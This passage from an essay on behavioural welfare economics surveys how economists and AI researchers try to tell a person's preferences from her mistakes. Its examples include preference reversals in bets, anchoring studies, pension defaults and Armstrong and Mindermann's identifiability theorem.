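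So the refinement brings back some of the assumptions in a milder form. The observer has to assume, as a normative matter, that people who understand their options choose well by their own standards. He must also decide which facts a person needs to understand. But he can often check whether she understood them, whereas he can't check the claim that a whole planner is correct.

### The case against recovering well-being

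Bernheim accepts these costs because he thinks the alternative is worse. His lecture *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) considers economists who model how people decide and then infer from choices what is good for them. This works only if the model is literally true, and many models fit the same choices. He describes a process in which one ranking represents a person's well-being and an unrelated one dictates her choices, and a "masochistic" process that selects the worst option. These closely resemble two examples that Armstrong and Mindermann published nine years later, the planner that ignores the reward function and the negated pair. Bernheim grants that his examples are contrived, but asks on what grounds an observer may exclude them, and where the exclusions should stop.

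He also gives a realistic example. Many economists use a model in which people give full weight to today and reduce the weight of every later day by an extra factor. Suppose the factor is one half and there is no other discounting. A woman can have something worth 10 to her on Friday or something worth 15 on Saturday. On Friday she compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the 10. If she had decided on Monday, she would have compared 5 with 7.5 and taken the 15.

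The usual interpretation is that she cares about all days equally and is irrationally drawn to the present, so she should wait for the 15. But the same choices fit a woman who cares half as much about each successive day and whose mistake is to worry too much about the distant future, in which case the 10 is better for her. She might also have a patient self and an impatient self who bargain over every decision. Bernheim lists six interpretations, each with different implications for her welfare. Brain scans can show separate regions responding to immediate and delayed rewards, but they can't show which region is responsible for the mistake.

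Some economists reply that they test their models and keep only those that pass. Bernheim answers that a rival model that makes the same predictions will pass the same tests. In his 2016 paper, he wonders whether economists who favour the patient interpretation are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them. The unambiguous choice relation does not rank the woman's two options, which seems right if nobody can justify discarding either choice.

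Bernheim is equally doubtful about measuring well-being by asking people how happy they are. Suppose people answer on a scale from 1 to 7 and use 4 to mean "about as happy as I expect to be". If a country grows richer and people's well-being and expectations rise by the same amount, those who answered 4 before will still answer 4. Surveys in which reported happiness does not rise with income are therefore compatible with any relationship between income and well-being. His 2016 paper adds the example of people with colostomies, who report being about as happy as everyone else but are often willing to pay large sums to reverse the operation.

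### What Bernheim changed

By 2016 Bernheim had given up some of his earlier positions. He doesn't list them, but comparing the papers shows that he changed his view of why choices matter. In 2008 he and Rangel suggested that choices might deserve respect simply because they are choices, whereas by 2016 he respected them because they express a person's judgement about her own well-being. He assumes that people are the best judges of their own well-being when they understand the consequences of their options, and that they choose what they judge to be best for themselves.

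Discarding choices also plays a larger part in 2016. The earlier paper used it to sharpen the results, but now it is the first of two steps. The observer first identifies the choices that deserve respect and then applies the unambiguous choice relation to them. Bernheim shows that no other criterion meets three requirements: it must not rank options in a circle, it must rank x above y if the person never picks y when x is available, and it must not count any of the remaining choices as a mistake. The last two requirements are enough by themselves, because the second makes the criterion include every ranking in the relation and the third keeps it from including any others.

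Bernheim and Rangel had avoided taking a position on whether people have true preferences. Bernheim now thinks they probably don't, and that people weigh their many feelings only when they have to choose or answer a question. Infante and colleagues also reject the idea of a purified preference hidden beneath people's errors.

He still doesn't base welfare on happiness surveys, but he thinks they can help predict what people would choose if they had the chance. Nobody can buy a lower risk of oil spills, for example, but survey answers may help economists estimate how much people would pay to reduce that risk. He prefers to base welfare on choices because someone who chooses for herself has the same aim as someone who advises on her behalf. A woman at a party may say that wine would make her happier than soda but still take the soda because she has to drive home, a concern that her answer about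 happiness may not reflect.

Bernheim also considers an economist who claims that Norman prefers salad but never orders it because habit always gets in the way. If no setting would lead Norman to order salad, Bernheim refuses to believe that he would be better off with it. This is a sensible response to Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair, and most people would agree. But it relies on Bernheim's assumption that people choose what they judge best for them, and Norman's orders can't confirm that assumption.

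### Inferring welfare from a model of error

Rubinstein and Salant take the opposite approach. They assume a person has a ranking that reflects his welfare, state how they think his choices distort it, and look for the rankings that could have produced his behaviour.

In one of their examples, someone chooses from three options in alphabetical order, say apple pie, brownie and custard. On Mondays he takes custard if it is available, otherwise apple pie, and brownie only if neither is available. On Fridays he takes apple pie if it is available, then custard, then brownie. The unambiguous choice relation ranks both apple pie and custard above brownie but does not rank apple pie against custard.

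Rubinstein and Salant suppose that the diner is a satisficer, who stops at the first dessert that is good enough, and that his standards vary from day to day. On Mondays he passes over apple pie and brownie to reach custard, so neither is good enough that day, and custard must be better than both. When custard has run out, nothing is good enough, so he goes back for the better of the other two, which is apple pie. On Fridays his standards are lower, and apple pie is good enough. The only ranking that fits these choices is custard first, then apple pie, then brownie. His choices reveal the full ranking only because apple pie isn't good enough for him every day, and this variation avoids the limit that Benkert and Netzer found.

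The observer can test this model to some extent. In one version, the satisficer can't go back, so he has to take the last dessert if none is good enough. On Mondays, he would then take the brownie from a menu of apple pie and a brownie. The man takes the apple pie, so the observer can reject this version.

But other models also fit the man's choices. Rubinstein and Salant describe people who give a bonus to whatever a website highlights. If the website highlights custard on Mondays and nothing on Fridays, his Friday choices show his true ranking, which is apple pie, custard, brownie. The satisficing model instead ranks custard above apple pie. An observer who can't rule out either model knows only that both desserts are better for the man than brownie, and the unambiguous choice relation shows this without any model.

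A model of error can even overturn a ranking that every observation supports. Suppose a man ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. He puts b above a both times. Rubinstein and Salant imagine an observer who assumes that anyone who reverses two options also reverses the order of everything between them. Only two true rankings would then fit both observations, c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and both put a above b. If the true ranking is c, a, b, d, he swapped a and b the first time and reversed the entire list the second time.

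They present this as a strength, since people can make the same mistake every time. It also shows how much the conclusion depends on the model. Someone who acted on the model would give the man a when he had said twice that he would rather have b, so the evidence for the model would need to be very good. Rubinstein and Salant accept that an observer may make different conjectures in different contexts, and hold that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions about welfare without such assumptions.

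### Pensions and compound interest

Economists have applied Bernheim's method to practical questions, where it sometimes gives clearer answers than the theory suggests. Bernheim describes an experiment on financial education that he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. One asset pays what $10 would grow to in 15 days at 6% interest compounded daily. Another pays $24 after 15 days, which is the same amount to within a few cents. Suppose Norman would pay up to $12 for the first and $16 for the second. If he also fails a test on compound interest, the researchers can discard his choices about the first asset and conclude that it is worth $16 to him, so a bad decision about that asset could cost him at most $4.

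The course they tested greatly improved people's knowledge of compound interest and raised what they would pay for assets like the first one, which people tend to undervalue. But it didn't improve their welfare overall, because people responded to the course's motivational parts rather than its substance and raised their valuations indiscriminately. The course would have seemed successful if it had been judged only by knowledge or by the average change in behaviour.

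Bernheim also studied American workplace pensions with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov. Most workers keep whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default, as if changing it were extremely costly. In other frames, for instance if they had to commit a day in advance, the apparent cost might be tiny. The researchers could still compare defaults without deciding which frame showed what workers really wanted, because only workers who change their rate incur the cost, and it is low for most of them. Suppose nine workers in ten keep the default and act as if changing it would cost them $2,000, while the tenth changes it and acts as if that costs $20. Depending on the frame, the researchers subtract either $20 or almost nothing from the tenth worker's welfare, and they never subtract the $2,000. The range of outcomes they could not rank was therefore surprisingly small.

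## The view that there is often no settled preference to find

By 2016 Bernheim suspected that people weigh their feelings only when they have to choose. If he is right, Mira may have no ranking of cake and fruit until she reaches the counter, and no model of her planner will uncover one. Psychologists call preferences formed this way "constructed". The main evidence for them is experiments in which people value the same things differently depending on how they are asked.

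### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safe bet, likely to win a modest sum, and a risky bet, with a smaller chance of winning much more. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

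The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price they would accept for each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculate that random slips alone would have made the two kinds of reversal about equally common. Students also rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the ones they kept, so indifference doesn't explain the result either.

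In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money. They went through the bets three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the last round counted. Six still reversed in every pair where they chose the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes. The experimenter then tried to persuade these eleven to change their answers. Suppose a student would rather play the safe bet but values it at $4 and the risky one at $7. The experimenter can sell him the risky bet for $7, swap it for the safe one, and buy that back for $4, which leaves the student $3 poorer and without either bet. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this trick. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas too (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference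 in Gambling*).

Neither choices nor prices are obviously the better guide to what people want. A defender of stable preferences can say that the choices were right and the prices wrong. The students priced risky bets at an average of $3.56 above their expected value, which does look like a mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little. But in a further experiment, the size of the possible loss strongly affected which bet people chose and had no such effect on their prices, while the size of the possible win affected their prices but not their choices. The choices are therefore odd too, since most people care about both what they could win and what they could lose.

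### Prices that follow a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and two bottles of wine. They asked each student whether she would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number. She then stated the most she would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16 for the keyboard, while those in the highest fifth offered an average of $56.

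More than 95% of the students nevertheless valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If her number is 25 and she happens to accept the ordinary wine at that price, she will also have to accept the better one. Her later answers fit the first, although the first could easily have been different. A shopper who remembers her choices and sticks to them could therefore pass every consistency test economists have devised without having had a preference to begin with.

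People may be unsure what a keyboard is worth. To rule out this explanation, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise so that they would know exactly what they were pricing. People who had first considered hearing it again for 10 cents later asked for 40 cents on average to listen to such noises, compared with 60 cents for those who had first considered 50 cents.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect on prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the first experiment in a laboratory with random numbers from a computer. The table compares their results with the original ones.

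| Experiment | People stated | Keyboard, lowest numbers | Keyboard, highest numbers | Correlation between number and price, six products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Most they would pay | $16 | $56 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, 79 people | Least they would accept | $39 | $47 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, 78 people | Most they would pay | $31 | $28 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

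They found no effect on prices for lotteries. They had changed some of the products and moved the experiment out of the classroom, which they accept may explain the difference, but an effect that disappears after such small changes is not robust.

Researchers also disagree about a later replication by Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List. According to the Nottingham School of Economics, it found a more modest effect and showed that calls for a radical revision of economics were premature. On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) reply that the results were entirely consistent with the original and that Maniadis, Tufano and List were wrong to report a failure. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, write that irrelevant numbers reliably influence people's guesses about facts, but that studies of what people would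 pay have had inconsistent results. The keyboard prices are therefore weaker evidence for constructed preferences than the reversals between bets.

### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists accept that context affects choices but still hope to recover a person's purified preferences, the ones she would have if she reasoned without error. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains how the shell distorts her choices, but nobody explains how the agent inside forms its preferences or why they would be consistent. Infante and colleagues find the same assumption in Sunstein and Thaler's work on nudges. Sunstein and Thaler say that customers in a cafeteria have no well-formed preferences about the food, since the order in which it is displayed affects what they take. Yet they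 also want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which requires a judgement that doesn't depend on the order.

Infante and colleagues test the idea on an imaginary man called Joe, who behaves much like Mira. They give him unlimited intelligence, knowledge and self-control but leave his feelings unchanged. This improved Joe knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he can follow his inclination to take whichever is in front without making an error in reasoning. Even if a rational person must have a ranking, the improved Joe would have to make one up, and there is no reason to think that the ordinary Joe already has it.

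The argument shows that purification can fail, but not how often it does. If Joe cared far more about his health than about taste, his improved self would take the fruit wherever it was placed.

Infante and colleagues also discuss Leonard Savage, who once found that his preferences violated his own axioms. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. He then pictured each gamble as a hundred numbered tickets. In both pairs, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he picked, so he decided that only the other 11 should matter. On those he preferred the certain $500,000, so he changed his second answer and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it was the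 only correct way to resolve the conflict. The fact that Savage settled on a preference doesn't show that he had it all along.

They accept that some mistakes are clear. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely say she wanted to pay less. They also don't object to a doctor who reconciles an unconscious patient's conflicting survey answers to decide on a treatment, as long as she doesn't claim to have found his true preferences.

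### Valuing opportunities instead

One response is to stop ranking outcomes on people's behalf. Sugden proposes an opportunity criterion, which Thoma (2020) discusses in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Under this criterion, a person is better off whenever she gains an option and loses none. If the cafeteria adds yoghurt and keeps the cake and fruit, Mira is better off even if she never eats the yoghurt. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens, whereas most welfare economists advise an imagined planner. He thinks people who know their choices depend on context may still want officials to respect those choices.

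The criterion avoids claims about what Mira really wants, but it helps very little with the director's problem. Swapping the desserts leaves Mira with the same two options, so by this criterion neither order is better. It also cannot compare a line of cake and fruit with a line of yoghurt and fruit, because neither contains everything in the other. And some people are worse off with more options, such as the guest who would be happy with the large slice of cake if her host hadn't let her choose.

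Thoma doesn't think economists need to go this far. She agrees that purified preferences are a mistake. If they are meant to be real states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against her own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what a person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. For example, a person might have no desire to read if she already knew everything, but that wouldn't justify taking away her books now.

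Thoma's solution is to base welfare on people's desires about features of the options, such as taste and health. These desires may be too vague to produce a complete ranking. Suppose cake scores 4 for taste and 1 for health, fruit scores 2 and 4, and stale bread scores 1 for both. If Mira gives health a weight of w and taste a weight of 1 − w, the totals are

cake: 4 − 3w,  fruit: 2 + 2w,  bread: 1.

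Cake is better than fruit if w is below 0.4, and fruit is better if w is above 0.4. Suppose Mira's desires determine only that w is between 0.3 and 0.6. Either dessert is then a reasonable choice for her, and the order can determine which one she takes without her making a mistake. Both desserts are better than bread at every weight in the range. Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation gives the same rankings if she takes each dessert at some lunches and never takes the bread. Thoma concludes that their method survives Infante and colleagues' criticism, because it can leave cake and fruit unranked without attributing a hidden ranking to her.

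This account of Mira is attractive, but her lunches don't confirm it, because she may give health a weight of exactly 0.6 and get distracted whenever the cake comes first. Thoma presumes that a choice is reasonable unless there is clear evidence that the person misunderstood her options. That is kinder than presuming that Mira is confused, but it is still an assumption about her planner. Thoma also worries about her own proposal, because it lets an economist correct people's choice of means while deferring to them about ends. Someone who defers to people even when they are wrong about what is good for them may ask why means should be different.

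### Judging choices bad without a true preference

In 2016 Hausman disputed the charge that Sunstein and Thaler rely on an inner rational agent. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he accepts the charge and tries to justify their policies differently. He gives the example of his friend Mary, who is nearly diabetic, eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a party and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in the mousse, so she had no false belief to correct. Hausman sees no good way to establish that her real self is the one who abstains. She might instead be an epicure who hasn't yet shaken off a strict upbringing.

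He judges her choice by rules of thumb about what is good for most people. Fruit is healthier than mousse, health is good, and mousse has no other advantage that generally matters. These rules don't require a theory of well-being, and hardly anyone disputes them. He thinks they justify putting the fruit in a more prominent place, since anyone who wants the mousse can easily take it.

Under Hausman's proposal, the director should put the fruit first. But this answer doesn't depend on anything about Mira, so following it means giving up on finding out what she wants. The proposal also doesn't help where no rule of thumb applies, such as in a choice between two wines. And although Hausman defends nudges partly because they are weak, the order of the desserts completely determines what Mira eats, even though she is free to reach past the fruit.

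Barnes (2024), in *Repudiated Preferences*, thinks Hausman gives up on people's own preferences too soon. She separates the question of which preferences make people better off from that of which ones a government may try to satisfy without being objectionably paternalistic. To answer the second, she looks at the nudges people use on themselves. A smoker who throws away a packet she has just bought still wants to smoke, but she doesn't believe smoking will make her life better. Barnes calls her desire to smoke a repudiated preference.

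Repudiation shows which preference the smoker wants to lose, but not what she wants instead, because she does not know that yet. She may switch to vaping, consume more nicotine and regret it, and still be glad that she no longer smokes. Barnes therefore distinguishes repudiation from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a second-order desire, a desire to have a particular desire.

Barnes would let governments help people move away from what they have repudiated. Governments could let people register such preferences, or look for signs of them, such as searches for advice on quitting. She admits that this would cost more than ordinary nudging and that no single policy would suit everyone. It is also hard to push someone away from one thing without pushing her towards another. If Mira asks the director to stop her taking cake and the only other dessert is fruit, he has to steer her towards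 the fruit.

Repudiation is more specific evidence than a record of lunches, but an observer still has to interpret it. A smoker may throw away her cigarettes because her husband is watching. Even if she is sincere, the observer has to trust the judgement she made then over the one she makes when she buys the next packet. Barnes argues that it would be more paternalistic to tell her she is wrong about her own mistakes. That gives a government good reason to believe her, but it doesn't show that she is right.

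### Preference as a stance

These writers mostly ask whether a particular person has a particular preference. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong makes the broader claim that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, and never simply a fact about the agent.

Armstrong builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts behavior by treating something as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works well for a program that plays the board game Go, whereas physics works better for planets. Armstrong's preference stance also separates an agent's wants from its rationality, but it allows the agent to be irrational. It is meant to find out what the agent wants so that someone can satisfy those wants.

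The difference in purpose matters because only the intentional stance can be tested. If the program doesn't make the predicted move, the observer has described it badly. The compatible accounts of Mira all predict the same lunches, so her lunches can't be used to choose between them.

Armstrong thinks people overlook this because their built-in ability to read one another also helps them predict behavior, so the division between wants and mistakes seems to be a feature of the world. He compares relying on this ability to believing that Thor is angry, which people find easier to grasp than electromagnetism even though an angry god is far more complicated. An AI system without our empathy could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks that conclusion would not be wrong.

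A reader called Veedrac objected that some preferences are plainly facts, such as Veedrac's own preference for a happy life over one of pure agony. We could measure temperature on a scale where higher numbers mean colder, but that wouldn't make it a matter of interpretation whether fire is hotter than ice. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, and that it is enough for people to have preferences as judged by their own empathy and reflection. Veedrac then asked about an observer who fully understood conscious experience. That question falls outside Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns only what follows from behaviour.

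Veedrac seems right about agony. Armstrong's view is more plausible for someone like Mira, whose feelings may not favour either dessert.

### How many preferences are unsettled

An example from Hausman suggests a limit to this view. Maryanne has been a vegetarian for years and won't suddenly order a steak. But when she chooses among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes in a Chinese restaurant, she may make up her ranking on the spot, and a different font on the menu might have changed it.

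Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Las Vegas gamblers know about bets, and their preferences still reversed. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment with ordinary coffee mugs, in which students who already had a mug wanted $7.12 for it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another experiment, office workers chose among familiar snacks, such as apples, for the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier.

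How close the options are seems to matter more. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets with nearly equal average values, and nobody would expect a reversal between a bet worth $4 and one worth 40 cents. In the keyboard experiment, the students' prices shifted a lot, but nearly all the students still ranked the keyboard above the trackball. Even when people have no exact price, they may have firm limits. The student who would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for a bottle of wine has a settled preference for the wine over $4 and for $40 over the wine.

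So the evidence supports a moderate version of the view. People often don't have exact valuations, or a ranking of options that are close overall but good in different ways. But the evidence gives little reason to doubt that they prefer dessert to stale bread, or health to illness. The problem is therefore more serious for economists who need a person's exact willingness to pay than for a friend who wants to know whether she likes fruit.

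### Unknowable or indeterminate

Dietrich and List's distinction allows two readings of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Mira may have a preference that cannot be known from her behaviour, or her preference may be indeterminate.

The weights on taste and health illustrate the difference between an unknowable preference and an indeterminate one. Suppose the director puts the cake first. If Mira's weight on health is 0.3, she gets the better dessert and her regret is 0. If it is 0.6, she gets 2.2 when she could have had 3.2, so her regret is 1. If her preference is unknowable, one weight in the range is the true one, and her regret is a definite number that the director can't work out. He has reason to look for other evidence and to worry about guessing wrong. If her preference is indeterminate, her regret has no definite value. Neither order would wrong her, though serving only bread still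 would.

The theorem is compatible with both readings. It can't be what makes a preference indeterminate, because it applies equally to every preference. The behaviour of a man who avoids agony fits a reward function on which he wants agony and always fails to get it. If that made his preference indeterminate, there would be no fact about whether he wants to be in agony, which is very hard to believe. The case for indeterminacy has to come from psychological experiments, like those with bets and mugs, which cover only some preferences.

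The experiments also don't prove that people lack a settled preference whenever they contradict themselves. A student who chooses one bet but asks a higher price for the other may have no settled preference, or she may have one and be bad at setting prices. Similarly, Mira's lunches can't show whether she prefers either dessert, and the theorem implies that they can't show which one she prefers if she does.

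## What could separate a preference from a mistake

To learn more about Mira than her lunches can show, the director has to assume something about how she decides, or collect other evidence and assume something about what it means. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. Favoring simple explanations doesn't seem to be enough. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have tried more specific assumptions, each of which can separate wants from mistakes in some cases.

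### Bets that expose a false belief

Köszegi and Rabin start with mistakes that an observer can check against the facts. In their hypothetical example, a woman bets on a fair coin. Her bets imply that she gives tails a 50% chance before any flips, 55% after six heads in a row, and 45% after six tails in a row. The true chance is always 50%. She seems to commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

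The observer doesn't have to take her word for these odds. He tells her he will draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and asks her to name a cutoff q beforehand. If r is below q, she bets on tails, and if tails comes up she wins $1 with probability 1 − r. Otherwise she bets on heads, and if heads comes up she wins $1 with probability r. If she believes tails has probability p, the bet on tails gives her a p(1 − r) chance of the dollar, and the bet on heads gives her a (1 − p)r chance. The bet on tails is better exactly when r is less than p, so she does best by naming p as her cutoff.

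This works if she prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one, and if a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. Her bets can't confirm the second assumption, for the same reason that the election expert's bets couldn't separate her beliefs from her values. But an economist who rejects it has to say that this woman likes betting on tails after six heads, likes betting on heads after six tails, and has neither preference before the first flip. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky", and most people would agree.

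An observer who accepts that she is mistaken about the coin can learn more about what she wants. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse, and that after six tails she has the opposite preference. She is assigning blueberries to the side she thinks is more likely to come up, so she must prefer them to huckleberries. An economist who attributed her bets to a strange taste for betting could not infer which berries she prefers.

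The same method can test what people believe about themselves. The observer asks a person to name an option and pays her a small amount only if she later picks it. The payment has to be too small to change what she does. If she always names exercise and then always watches television, she is wrong about her own behaviour. But if she exercises a quarter of the time, even with so small a payment, she may have named exercise to give herself a reason to go. Köszegi and Rabin say they found no way to measure beliefs in cases like that.

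A bet can also show that someone made a mistake without showing which of her choices it was. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would choose that now, but asks for them during labour. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is better for her. Or she may have wanted a natural birth all along and lost her resolve, in which case it would have been better to hold her to her first choice. They suggest looking for other predictions on which the two explanations differ.

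Bets are also hard to interpret when a person already has something at stake. An investor with money in the stock market will be poorer if it falls, so an extra dollar is worth more to her in that case. Her bets on the market partly reflect this.

The director could ask Mira each morning to bet on which dessert she will take. If she always bets on the fruit but takes the cake whenever it comes first, she has misjudged herself, and the director still faces the same two explanations as with the pregnant woman. If she predicts her choices correctly, she has no false belief for him to correct.

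### People whom the frame does not affect

Another way to learn about preferences is to study people who choose the same thing in every frame. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) applies this to workplace pensions. Suppose 50 of every 100 workers enrol when they have to opt in, and 90 stay enrolled when they have to opt out. The 50 who opted in would presumably also stay in a plan that enrolled them automatically, and the 10 who opted out would presumably not have opted in. So 60 workers in 100 choose the same thing under both defaults, and 50 of those 60, or 83%, favour enrolling. The other 40 follow the default.

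The observer never has to see the same worker under both defaults. He needs three assumptions:

- the workers who face each default are alike, as they would be if chance decided who faced which;
- nobody does the opposite of whatever the default is;
- workers who would choose the same thing under both defaults prefer what they choose.

The last of these connects choices to preferences. It is much weaker than assuming that everyone chooses well, because it allows all 40 followers to be choosing badly. The calculation therefore gives no information about what those 40 want. The share of all workers who favour enrolling could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the 40 favours it, to 90%, if all of them do.

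Goldin (2015) argues in *Which Way To Nudge?* that the followers matter most when an employer sets a default, since the others get what they want either way. Sunstein and Thaler had suggested picking the default that fewest people reject. In the example, 10 workers reject automatic enrolment and 50 reject the opposite default, so Sunstein and Thaler's rule favours automatic enrolment. But these workers are all consistent choosers, so it would still favour automatic enrolment even if all 40 followers would be better off without the pension.

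To find out what the followers want, an observer could use what Goldin calls a revelatory frame, one in which the observer thinks everyone picks what they prefer. A form with two boxes and no default might be one. Suppose 70 workers in 100 tick the box to enrol. These include the 50 consistent enrollers, so the other 20 must be followers, and half of the 40 followers want the pension. This inference depends on the form itself not influencing the choice. Goldin points out that a new employee may still see having no pension as normal, while one who had a pension in her last job may see enrolling as carrying on as before. The form also usually has a hidden default, because an employer is unlikely to dismiss someone for leaving it blank.

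Without a revelatory frame, an observer can estimate what the followers want only by assuming how they differ from everyone else. Goldin and Reck show how much this assumption matters, using records from a large American firm that switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1% before the switch and 85.9% after, which implies that 63.2% of the employees were consistent and that 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The table shows what this implies about the rest.

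| Further assumption about followers | Followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They are no keener on enrolling than consistent employees | 0% to 77.7% | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because too little is at stake to justify the effort of choosing | 56.1% | 69.2% |

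The data give some support to the second row, because groups with more consistent employees also contained more people who favoured enrolling. The last two rows both fit the enrolment records but differ by almost 15 points on what followers want. If the last assumption is right, though, a bad default does followers little harm, because any worker who stood to lose more than the effort of switching would have switched.

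Goldin and Reck also suggest making the choice easier for some people at random and seeing what those who stop following the default choose. In their invented example, this raises the share of people who choose consistently from 75% to 95%, and the share who consistently choose one of the two options from 40% to 45%. So only a quarter of the people who became consistent (5 of 20 percentage points) prefer that option, compared with more than half of those who were consistent from the start (40 of 75). This is direct evidence about the people who stopped following the default, but not about those who still follow it.

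The method fails if people make the same mistake whatever the default, as a short-sighted worker might by refusing a pension either way. Goldin notes in *Libertarian Quasi-Paternalism* that people who recommend nudging workers into pensions often call workers short-sighted, which could be equally true of those who follow the default and those who don't. The firm's records offer some reassurance. The groups that seemed least keen to enrol were also the most likely to leave the firm within two years, before they had earned the right to keep the employer's contributions, so they may have had a good reason to stay out.

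Mira is a follower, so the director can use other diners' choices to infer her preference only if she resembles them. If 50 of 60 consistent diners take the fruit wherever it stands, he might guess that she would like fruit too. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that some people think followers have no preference that anyone needs to respect. On that view, the analysis covers only the 60 consistent diners.

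### Looking inside the decision

Economists could also study how people arrive at their choices. Köszegi and Rabin point out that people's statements, smiles and brain activity are observable too, often more directly than their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to ask how much this would help.

Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Only the two remaining tens would beat it, and Bob is unlikely to have both, but he has been betting as if his cards were very strong. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she calls because his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens and she will lose. Calling is rational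 for either goal, even though the two goals are opposites.

Now suppose Alice is a computer program and the observer can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is more than half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is less than half. The first seems to want money, and the second seems to want Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this inference works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. A programmer could have given it any name, and human brains have no labelled variables.

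The observer could also tell these two programs apart by watching more hands, because one responds to the cards and the other to Bob. Choosing between two readings of the same program is harder. Suppose something in Alice's head computes a number from the cards, and she calls whenever that number is above a half. If the number is her estimate of her chance of winning, she wants money. But it could be her estimate of her chance of losing, which is wrong because she learned the ranking of poker hands upside down. In that case she wants Bob to win. Her behaviour and her brain are the same on both readings.

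To decide between the two readings, the observer can check what else the number affects. Suppose a high number also leads Alice to tell a friend that she will win and to plan how to spend the pot. Under the second reading, those would be further mistakes, all reversed in the same way, which is possible but hard to believe. Here the observer assumes that people mostly say what they think and that a state in someone's head means roughly the same thing wherever it has an effect.

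Armstrong and Mindermann add that if Alice is human, we would normally look at what she does when she already knows Bob's cards. But they say that anyone who interprets other people's behaviour is already making a huge number of normative assumptions.

An internal view would help less with Mira. It might show that a dessert's pull on her is stronger when it comes first in the line, and even how much stronger. The director would still have to decide whether the extra pull reflects something she wants, such as saving a few steps, or interferes with what she wants.

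### Learning preferences and biases together

An AI system could try to learn a person's mistakes from her behaviour, along with her preferences, instead of deciding in advance which mistakes she makes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is an early example. It describes a program that allows for the possibility that people have false beliefs or give too much weight to whatever is close at hand. The program calculates how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases is, given what the person did.

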